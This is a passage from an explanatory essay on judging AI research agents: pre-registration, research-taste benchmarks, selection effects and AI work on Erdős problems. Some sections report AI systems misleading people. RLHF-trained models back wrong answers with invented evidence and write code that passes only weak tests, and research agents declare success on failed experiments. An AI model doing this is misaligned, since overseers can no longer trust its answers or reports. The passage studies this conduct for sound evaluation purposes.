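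More accurate models tended to produce reasoning that helped weaker models less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate models, and its reasoning helped the most. The study didn't test human readers, who might be put off by how long and repetitive Kimi's reasoning is.

### Writing up a method before seeing the results

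Anyone who already knows that a method worked can easily invent a reason why. Chen and colleagues made this harder for agents that were trying to reduce bad behavior in AI models. Before training a model, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper with the motivation, at least five references, the training data and the settings, but no results. The system locked the text and later published it alongside the score.

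An AI monitor also compared each paper with the code. It rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper, or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. If the monitor is reliable, people can learn from the paper what the agent planned to do, without working it out from the code.

The agent's explanation can still be wrong, since a method may work for another reason or score well by luck. Agents could help readers more by also committing to predictions, such as which benchmark should improve most and which change to the method should remove the improvement. If the predictions failed, readers would have a reason to doubt the explanation even if the score was good.

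### When a convincing explanation is false

Training a model to satisfy readers may make its explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate. Readers' ratings can't show whether an explanation is honest or just says what the readers would have concluded anyway.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained language models using rewards meant to imitate human approval, then asked people to judge the models' work. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

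Training the model made people approve of its answers more often but barely made the answers more accurate. With one of the training rewards, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. They accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a second task, models learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

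Readers had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is far too much to read carefully in that time. The reward for programming depended on only the two easiest tests, so it's not surprising that the programs failed harder ones.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, report a more serious problem with the 2024 study, which is that major bugs made its training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training leads models to mislead people, but the incentive is still a good reason not to rely on readers' ratings.

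Developers can train against persuasive falsehoods directly, as Kirchner and colleagues did with the sneaky prover, but that training required knowing the right answer to every problem. For an open research question, nobody can tell the trainer which of two convincing explanations is false.

Another reply is to reward explanations for what readers can do afterwards instead of how satisfied they feel. The charity could score its agent by how well volunteers predict which photographs the method will skip. A catchy but false story would then earn a low score, as long as the test included photographs for which its predictions are wrong. Kim and colleagues' proposal for teaching by conversation would need a similar safeguard. They consider it less suitable for high-stakes situations where the model may be deceptive.

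Even this kind of test can reward a false explanation if it covers too few cases. For more than a thousand years, students of Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the center of the universe, could predict the planets' positions in the sky quite well. They would have failed a test on the phases of Venus, which Ptolemy's system gets wrong, but nobody could see those phases until Galileo had a telescope.

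## How far experts and AI judges agree on promising research

Research agents can propose more ideas than anyone can test, so someone has to choose which ones to test. Research taste is the ability to judge, before there are results, which ideas are worth pursuing.

Suppose the bird charity's agent proposes ten ways to deal with mislabeled photographs. The charity can afford to try only one, so it asks an adviser to choose. It could measure the adviser's taste by seeing how often other experts make the same choice. This is cheap and works even for ideas that nobody can test, but the experts may all be wrong. The charity could instead pay to try all ten and see whether the adviser's choice did best. This measures what the charity cares about, but it costs much more and requires an outcome that people can observe.

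### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured taste in AI safety research by testing whether AI models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers. They collected 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's research fellowship and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have motivated them. They added some questions of their own, and Claude then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions.

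Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the results. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and recorded their confidence. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. Neither pair heard the other's discussion, so Baig and colleagues could check how often the two pairs' preferences matched.

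| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Random guesses would agree 50% of the time. The study's summary highlights a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but this compares all the first scores with only the strongly confident revised ones. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when a researcher was strongly confident afterwards, and the 68% comes from just 58 comparisons. Still, the discussions may have done more than cancel out random errors, because averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%.

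Baig and colleagues built the final benchmark from pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 candidate pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92. The other researchers' scores favored the confident researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time, although this figure would have been between 70% and 82% if the limit had removed different pairs. Many pairs had no second researcher who had scored both proposals, so the estimate often combines scores from two people. Agreement was 83% when a second researcher had scored both, but this covers only 50 pairs.

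Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 AI models that Baig and colleagues tested, chose the correct proposal 60% of the time. This is weak evidence of taste, because if all 19 had guessed at random on 92 unrelated pairs, the best would typically have scored about 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, which is slightly more encouraging.

One cause of the low scores was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time with the question shown and 47% with it hidden. There were only 18 such pairs, but most of the other models showed the same pattern.

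Models also seemed to recognize novelty, which researchers valued, while giving it little weight themselves. Baig and colleagues asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had little connection with the models' own preferences.

### What the filter leaves out

Nobody carried out the proposals, so Baig and colleagues could not find out which ones were good. They needed answers that other researchers would mostly share, and filtering for strong confidence was a reasonable way to get them. But researchers were strongly confident in fewer than one in five of the comparisons they made after discussion, so the benchmark leaves out most of the choices they faced. It also depends heavily on two of the ten researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92 answers, while four supplied none.

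Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 37%, someone had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or the text or the question was unclear. Talking can clear up most of these. In another 44%, the researchers disagreed about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, or they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

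In one such case, a researcher favored a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model's behavior, because it seemed a simple, basic first step. The other found it unoriginal and preferred another proposal. They understood each other's reasons but kept their original rankings.

Better taste may matter most for disputed ideas like these. Somebody will probably pursue an idea that every expert likes, but when experts are split, a better judge could change what people work on. A few great successes may also account for much of the value of research, in which case an idea that scores 5 from one expert and 1 from another could be a better bet than one that scores 3 from both. But the enthusiastic expert may just have missed a flaw, so disagreement alone is not a sign of merit. Someone has to try a good number of disputed ideas to learn which are worth backing.

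TASTE contains some disputed pairs, because the filter was based on one researcher's confidence and not on whether the others agreed. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores contradicted the official answer. If the others were right, a model with better taste would lose marks on those pairs.

Baig and colleagues also ran a more realistic test in December 2025. They generated 40 proposals with an earlier system, picked the best two and entered them in the fellowship's real selection process. The selectors didn't know that an AI system had written the two proposals, and nobody noticed. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

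### Agreement among conference reviewers

Experts also disagree about finished papers. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them. Most of the agreement was about which papers to reject. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives error rates from a 2021 repeat of the experiment. They imply that reviewers accepted only 48% of the papers their counterparts accepted and rejected 83% of the others. These two figures average about 66%, while guessing would average 50%.

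The 2014 organizers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, later checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among accepted papers, the reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure attention as well as quality, so this is only a rough test of the reviewers' taste.

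Experts seem to agree even less about ideas that nobody has tried. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 79 specialists in language processing review short proposals. They split each proposal's reviewers into two groups, used one group to pick out the best and worst quarters of the proposals, and checked whether the other group agreed. The groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 72% for a set of papers submitted to ICLR, another large AI conference. The best AI judge agreed with the human reviewers 53% of the time. The 56% and 53% are both closer to TASTE's original 53% than to its 77%, which covers only the choices that passed the filter.

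### What happened when people carried out the ideas

The same 2024 study compared 49 ideas from human experts with ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, at 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8 for the human ideas. The comparison was a little unfair to the humans, because 37 of the 49 had thought of their idea on the spot. The reviewers also gave little weight to feasibility, which had a correlation of only 0.10 with their overall scores, compared with 0.85 for excitement.

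In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested some of these ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an AI idea or a human one, without revealing which. The researchers spent an average of about 100 hours carrying out their ideas, and each wrote a short paper. New reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results out of 10.

| Average score | AI ideas, proposed | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, proposed | Human ideas, carried out |
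| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects this final difference could be due to chance.

Reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished papers could see that many methods barely beat simple alternatives. AI proposals also promised work that was too expensive to do. One proposal won praise for its plan to have native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer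 criticized the lack of human judges. Researchers replaced the human evaluation in six AI ideas this way, but leaving those ideas out didn't change the main result.

Ideas' scores as proposals were almost useless for predicting how the ideas would turn out. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. The correlations must be weak partly because of noise, since a few reviewers who often disagree can't measure an idea's quality precisely at either stage. The ideas were all about prompting language models, and they came from people or a model in 2024. But the result is a reason for caution about TASTE, because a model could learn to match experts' opinions of proposals without getting better at predicting which ones will succeed.

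### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

Passing peer review also shows that experts approve of a piece of research. Yamada and colleagues built The AI Scientist, which handles everything from the idea to the manuscript. With the organizers' permission, they submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR in 2025. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

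One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, while the other two fell short. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted the top-scoring paper, but Yamada and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any paper that got in.

The successful paper shows that an AI system could write something reviewers found acceptable with no human editing, but it is much weaker evidence that the system had good taste. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three typical papers would have had about a 78% chance of at least two acceptances. People had also chosen the most promising outputs at each stage. Yamada and colleagues concluded from their own review that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. Jeff Clune, one of the system's creators, told Scientific American that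 a paper took up to 15 hours and cost about $140 (*An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*). Someone could therefore submit a hundred papers for about $14,000 and wait for a few to be accepted.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) also reports one success in four attempts. The system's paper got into a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. One of the three AI reviewers found no significant weaknesses in it, while the human reviewer thought its scope was limited and its comparisons too easy. The other three attempts failed before producing a paper. The causes of failure that Trehan and Chopra list include weak taste in designing experiments and a tendency to declare success when an experiment had plainly failed.

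Both systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence of what current models could do. Even with a higher success rate, the accepted papers could still be wrong or go unused.

### Predicting what will work

Measuring taste by outcomes is harder, but several groups have tried. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning by how quickly they gathered citations, then asked AI models to predict the order from summaries. The models did badly, though the researchers suspected that citation speed was a poor measure of a paper's value.

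In 2025, Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues tested predictions about research ideas against experimental results instead of expert opinion. They took pairs of published ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked AI models to predict which had scored better on benchmarks. Ordinary models did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on past results and could look up related papers was right 77% of the time. On ideas about language processing, it scored 64%, while a group of human experts scored 49%. If experts can't predict which idea will work, training a model to agree with them may be the wrong goal.

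The newest test is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from October. It includes a forecasting exercise with 1,173 AI experiments. A model reads an experiment's plan and the scores of earlier experiments in the same project, then predicts that experiment's score. Jaffe and Sherburn divide the error by the average change between earlier scores. For example, if earlier scores changed by two points on average and a forecast was one point off, the error would be 0.5.

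Always predicting that the score wouldn't change gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have erred by at least 0.21, because running the same experiment twice gives different results. According to the trend Jaffe and Sherburn fitted, models have closed half the gap between these two figures. They have been improving slowly, by about 0.05 a year. No human experts did the same exercise, so it is unclear whether the models are ahead of them.

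The main part of *TasteVal* measures how well a model chooses experiments. A model or a human expert works on a fixed problem, such as selecting training data, and decides which experiment to run next. A separate AI agent writes all the code, so programming skill doesn't affect the score. If the best human expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach some result and the model needs 10, the model's taste score is twice the expert's. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems and scored 2.3 times the expert level on the other seven (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

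This is a much better result for AI than TASTE's 60%, but Jaffe and Sherburn measured a different skill. They chose problems with fast, reliable scores and didn't ask the models which problems were worth solving. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the taste scores of two earlier Claude models fell by half or more, though with so few problems this could be chance. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

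*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) tests whether models can anticipate what researchers will work on. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers from 2026. The models often picked the same topics and general methods as human researchers, but rarely the same specific approach. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas matched no human paper.

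*IdeaTaste* takes this as a sign that the unmatched ideas were weak directions rather than missed opportunities. That may be right, but the experts were rating proposals that nobody had carried out, and the 2025 study by Si and colleagues found that such ratings were nearly useless as predictions. Finding out would require carrying out a sample of the unmatched ideas.

### Can many cheap trials replace taste?

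In April 2026, Anthropic reported that nine agents had far outperformed two researchers, and suggested that trying many ideas might compensate for weak taste. Agents that can run many cheap experiments might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have chosen, and might also succeed in directions that such a researcher would have abandoned.

*TasteVal* defines taste so that someone with half as much needs twice the computing time to reach the same score. More computing can therefore make up for weaker taste, which is worthwhile if experiments are cheap enough. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including computing, while a run with a human expert cost $9,123. This approach works less well when people carry out the ideas by hand. At 100 hours per idea, one person would need about 50 years to test a thousand ideas the way Si and colleagues did.

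More trials help only if they differ from each other. Older models in *TasteVal* often kept adjusting the settings of their first solution, so extra time would probably have gained them little. In the 2024 study of research ideas, the system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. When Anthropic didn't give its agents different starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still beat the two researchers.

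Taste also helps when an agent can easily test every idea, because tests make mistakes. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ideas, of which ten work, and the test passes every good idea and 5% of the bad ones. About 60 ideas will pass, but only ten will be good. Now suppose someone with decent taste first discards 900 ideas, including two of the good ones. About 13 ideas will pass, and eight will be good. Repeating the test on the 60 would also filter out bad ideas that passed by luck, but not those that passed because of a flaw in the test.

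Anthropic's suggestion therefore seems right for well-defined tasks with accurate tests that are easy to run, as long as the agents explore different ideas. Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success and that most alignment problems are messier. Its researchers also relied on their own taste to choose that problem for the agents. For a less well-defined question, such as whether a training method will keep a much more capable model honest, there may be no test to run. People would still have to decide which arguments to take seriously, even if a thousand agents each wrote a different one.

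## Which results get noticed and which are missed

Experts and AI judges can choose only among the results that reach them, which are not a random sample of those produced. The resulting distortion is called a selection effect. Selection happens when researchers decide what to report, when readers decide what to look at, and when reviewers decide what is good. Selective reporting makes research agents look more capable than they are, and readers and reviewers may overlook results that deserve attention.

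### Why the best of many attempts looks too good

Suppose a research agent tries 150 methods that are all equally good. Each has a true score of 0.50, but the measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so about a third of the measured scores fall below 0.45 or above 0.55. The agent reports only the highest. The largest of 150 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.65 standard deviations above the middle, so the reported score will typically be

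0.50 + 2.65 × 0.05 ≈ 0.63.

The best of roughly 150 attempts in Anthropic's August study needed a caveat because the winning method was just lucky, and its score is about 0.13 too high. This inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts, and would be about 0.08 for the best of ten methods and 0.16 for the best of a thousand.

The bird charity could easily be fooled this way. Its agent's paper reported an improvement in the error rate from 12% to 10%. Suppose the agent had tried forty useless tricks and tested each on a different set of 1,000 photographs. If the true error rate is 12%, chance moves each measurement by about one percentage point, and the lowest of the forty measured error rates would typically be just under 10%.

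Usually some methods really are better than others. If the true scores of the 150 methods also varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, the top measured score would be about 0.19 above the average, and about half of that lead would be real. Choosing the top-scoring method would still be sensible, but finding out how good it is would require testing it again on fresh data and ignoring the first score.

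Selection also weakens evidence when people judge results by whether they look convincing. Landing a huge fish on a single trip is rare, but someone who fishes dozens of times and reports only the largest catch will often have one to show. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use this comparison to explain how generative AI produces false positives. If a worthless attempt looks convincing with probability *γ*, the chance that at least one of *m* independent worthless attempts does is

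1 − (1 − *γ*)ᵐ.

Suppose a worthless result looks convincing 2% of the time and a sound one 90% of the time. A single attempt is then 45 times as likely to look convincing if it is sound as if it is worthless. But the best of 20 independent attempts will look convincing 33% of the time even if all 20 are worthless, so it is only about three times as likely to look convincing if the attempts are sound.

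Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend running the whole procedure, including the choice of what to report, on a case with nothing to find. The charity's agent could test forty fake tricks that change only the random numbers used in training. If the best of them also seemed to cut the error rate by two points, the charity would have no reason to believe the original trick works.

A proof that Lean accepts does not have this problem, because it is valid however many times the agent failed first. But the failures still matter to anyone who wants to know how capable the agent is or how far to trust its proofs that Lean has not checked. An agent that rewrites a proof until some reader or AI checker approves it will sometimes produce one that is persuasive but wrong.

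### A full count on the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tried Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 problems that the site listed as open. They also reported the failures, on the advice of the Fields medalist Terence Tao.

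| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Candidate solutions after an AI check | 212 |
| Candidates that experts could grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

Experts judged 137 of the 200 candidates wrong, even though all of them had passed the AI check. Another 50 were valid but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask. For eight of the remaining 13, somebody had already published a solution that wasn't on the website's list. People had to examine about 42 candidates for each one that seemed new.

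Within a week, Feng and colleagues reclassified one solution as a rediscovery, which reduced the total to five, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with only four. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source.

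An announcement of 13 resolved problems would have been true, but it would not have told readers that most of the candidates were wrong. In a post that January, Tao (2026) explained that failures rarely become public because someone who tries an AI tool on an open problem and makes no progress has little reason to report it, and people on social media are less likely to share a failure. He estimated that the true success rate on Erdős problems was only one or two percent at the time, with most successes among the easiest problems. He praised a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records both failures and successes.

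Tao also warned about how to interpret a success. He noted that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. A problem may have stayed open for fifty years because nobody tried it. By August, Tao (2026) was complaining in a longer essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, that announcements often omit the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

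One remedy is to choose the problems in advance and report the results for all of them. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced successes "a numerator without a denominator". Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult open Erdős problems. Five AI models each had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, so one that found a correct argument but couldn't formalize it got no credit.

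Adamczewski and Bloom also describe an earlier test in which an agent tried all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had by then written in Lean. It resolved nine statements from seven problems, but it unambiguously settled only four of those problems, because some statements covered just one part of a problem or an easier variant.

OpenAI now discloses more about its models' unsuccessful attempts than it did in August. When it announced ten solved problems that month, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, remarked that there was no information on how many other problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Noam Brown of OpenAI said the model had tried other major problems without success. For the October release, OpenAI published statistics on the problems its model had tried.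 The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 (9%) and, by OpenAI's count, fully solved about 6%.

Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The model probably hadn't become worse. The problems may have been harder, and OpenAI used little computing power on each October result, whereas it had earlier run as many as 10,000 agents at once. To interpret a success rate, readers need to know which problems the model attempted and how much computing power it used on them.

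Failures can also be useful. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that scientists used to have a good reason to leave failed experiments unpublished, because finding someone else's failure took more effort than repeating it. Language models can now search and summarize huge numbers of failures. The models also learn from a published record that contains too many successes, so a research agent may predict that a method will work because its training data left out the failed attempts.

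### Solved problems are easier to notice than new ideas

When someone solves a famous problem, people who can't follow the solution still know that it matters. This may be one reason Erdős problems appear so often in news about AI. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 claims that AI-assisted papers make about open problems, and 14 of the claims concern Erdős problems. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described answers to these problems as AI's greatest successes in mathematics.

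A new concept or theory has no such label, since nobody was waiting for it. Tao considers theory building at least as important as problem solving, but nobody can list theories that don't exist yet. Bessis says he used one of his new definitions to solve a well-known conjecture in his field, which permanently raised his standing. He thinks the definition was the better work, but mathematicians give "zero points" for definitions.

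Working on problems can help mathematicians find new concepts. Bessis quotes another Fields medalist, Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but says that people can't find the right ones by pure thought. They need problems that can't be solved without a new concept. But Bessis thinks AI systems can now solve problems without new concepts.

In February 2026, Daniel Litt wrote that human authors often invented useful objects and terminology while solving the First Proof questions, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead". If so, the AI output contained few new concepts for anyone to miss. But Litt was describing much weaker models than today's, and a proof may use a new idea without naming it, which would leave readers to find the idea themselves.

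One possible example is a 199-page paper in the October release, which proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8. The mathematician Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. It wasn't a well-known open problem in its own right, but people noticed it at once because it was close to the most famous one in mathematics. Six weeks later, the proof of the full hypothesis made the theorem redundant. The paper's proof also includes a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with certain properties, that may still be useful, but a reader looking only for solved problems could now skip the paper.

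Publicly stated problems could also become scarce. In September Willison quoted Tao's warning that people are mining good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". Tao said that even a rumor of someone working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising directions to themselves. If they do, fewer results will solve publicly stated problems, which help outsiders see why a result matters.

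### Large fields and their established papers

Readers with too much to read tend to rely on papers they already know. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations. They found that when a field publishes more papers each year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already heavily cited. In electrical engineering, for example, the most-cited 1% of papers received about 9% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 17% when it published 100,000.

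The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. New papers were less likely ever to join it, and those that did usually rose quickly instead of gaining readers gradually. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new work by relating it to famous papers, so an idea with no obvious connection to any of them is easily overlooked. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist with fifty years in the field, calls the result ossification. By its figures, most disciplines now publish about 16 times as many papers as fifty years ago.

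Part of this pattern may be harmless. Large fields are often old, and their established papers may be famous because they are right. Citations are also a crude measure of what people have read.

Chu and Evans's explanation should apply to AI output if people do the reading. A release of 722 manuscripts in one day overloads readers more than anything in the study's data, and mathematicians responded by looking first for famous conjectures. The explanation may not apply if AI systems do the reading, since they can go through every paper. But an AI reader may still favor famous papers if its search tool ranks papers by citations, or if its training data mention famous papers far more often than obscure ones.

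Reputation also affects which results get noticed. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* reviews evidence that scientific success leads to more success. For example, papers with many citations tend to attract more. Although a research agent has no reputation of its own, the reputation of the company behind it may have helped the Riemann proof attract so many volunteer checkers.

### Do reviewers penalize novelty?

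Reviewers may undervalue an unusual idea even after reading it carefully. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. They measured novelty by looking for combinations of subject keywords that had not appeared in earlier papers. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

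The finding about expertise is quite strong, because random assignment sent the same proposal to both near and distant specialists. The finding about novelty is less well supported, because Boudreau and colleagues couldn't randomly make a proposal novel. The novel proposals may have been weaker in some other way, in which case low scores would be correct. The competition didn't show which proposals would have succeeded.

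In *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan tracked citations to papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 1% after about 15 years, but not in the first three years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. Citations of novel papers varied more, so an editor who avoided them reduced a real risk but also missed some of the best work.

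It is unclear whether reviewers treat novel AI-generated research in the same way. Reviewers in TASTE and the 2024 study by Si and colleagues did not seem to penalize novelty, but experts in *IdeaTaste* rated AI ideas low when they matched no human paper. These findings may be compatible, since reviewers could like a proposal that seems fresh and dislike one that is far from anything they know. A keyword count may also measure something different from a reviewer's impression of novelty.

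Boudreau and colleagues' finding about expertise could matter more for AI output. It suggests that reviewers are generous to work far from their own specialty, and they may miss flaws that a specialist would notice. Some AI-generated results may be far from everyone's specialty. Such a result could therefore lose marks for being novel and gain them because nobody knows enough to criticize it.

Wang and colleagues' finding applies most directly to AI judges. A model that learned research taste from early citations would undervalue papers that take longer to succeed. *TastyBench*, which ranked papers by how quickly they gathered citations, would give higher scores to models with this bias.

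### Discoveries that come too early

Some papers attract almost no attention for years and then suddenly become important. Bibliometricians, who study science through publication records, call them "sleeping beauties". In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues proposed a way to measure how long and how deeply a paper sleeps. They draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and add up how far the actual citations fall below the line:

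*B* = sum over years *t* of (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*),

where *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t* and *ℓₜ* is the height of the line. A paper whose citations rise steadily has *B* = 0. One with no citations in its first ten years and ten in the next has *B* = 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. If it slept for twenty years and then received twenty citations, *B* would be 190. *SciSciNet*, a public database for research on science, gives the value for more than 52 million articles.

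Ke and colleagues applied the measure to 22 million papers and found a continuous range from mild to extreme cases. Earlier methods used fixed cutoffs, which made their results less stable. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* reports that some papers that qualified under one such method no longer did in a newer dataset.

The most dramatic cases of delayed recognition seem to be rare. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* describes a study by Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield, which found that only 1.3 in every 10,000 papers were neglected at first and heavily cited later. At that rate, a collection of 722 papers would have about a 9% chance of containing at least one. But these studies can count only papers that somebody eventually noticed, because a good idea that nobody rediscovered looks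 the same in the data as a bad one. Long neglect also makes rediscovery less likely, according to earlier work summarized in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, so quite a few good papers may still be unrecognized.

Neglect can also have practical consequences. *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?* cites a finding that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were oriented toward applications.

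Researchers have proposed many causes of delayed recognition, and only some apply to machines. *Delayed Recognition* lists causes including information overload, conflict with existing theory, poor communication, too little promotion and the author's low standing. AI companies are unlikely to under-promote their results. Overload and conflict with existing theory apply to AI output at least as much as to human work, and so does poor communication if a proof's main idea is buried among routine steps.

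In 1972, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that some discoveries are missed because they are premature, meaning that people cannot connect their implications to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. His main example was the 1944 finding by Oswald Avery and two colleagues that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria. Biologists knew about the experiment, but many thought DNA was too repetitive a molecule to carry so much information. According to Stent, they largely failed to build on the finding until they knew more about DNA. Some scientists did respond quickly, including the chemist Erwin Chargaff, who redirected his research because of it.

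In one sense, a machine-checked theorem can't be premature under Stent's definition, because its formal proof connects it to accepted axioms entirely by simple logical steps. But Stent was concerned with steps that scientists can take in their own thinking, and nobody can think through 17 million lines of proof. Mathematicians could accept such a theorem on the day it appears and still wait years for the ideas they need to use its proof.

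AI systems may also help people find neglected results sooner. Eight of Aletheia's 13 meaningful answers to Erdős problems were published solutions that the list's maintainers hadn't found. Aletheia recovered these results for mathematicians who believed the problems were open, though the proofs weren't new. An agent could search for neglected AI-generated results in the same way, if someone had kept them.

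### Does skepticism hide more than it prevents?

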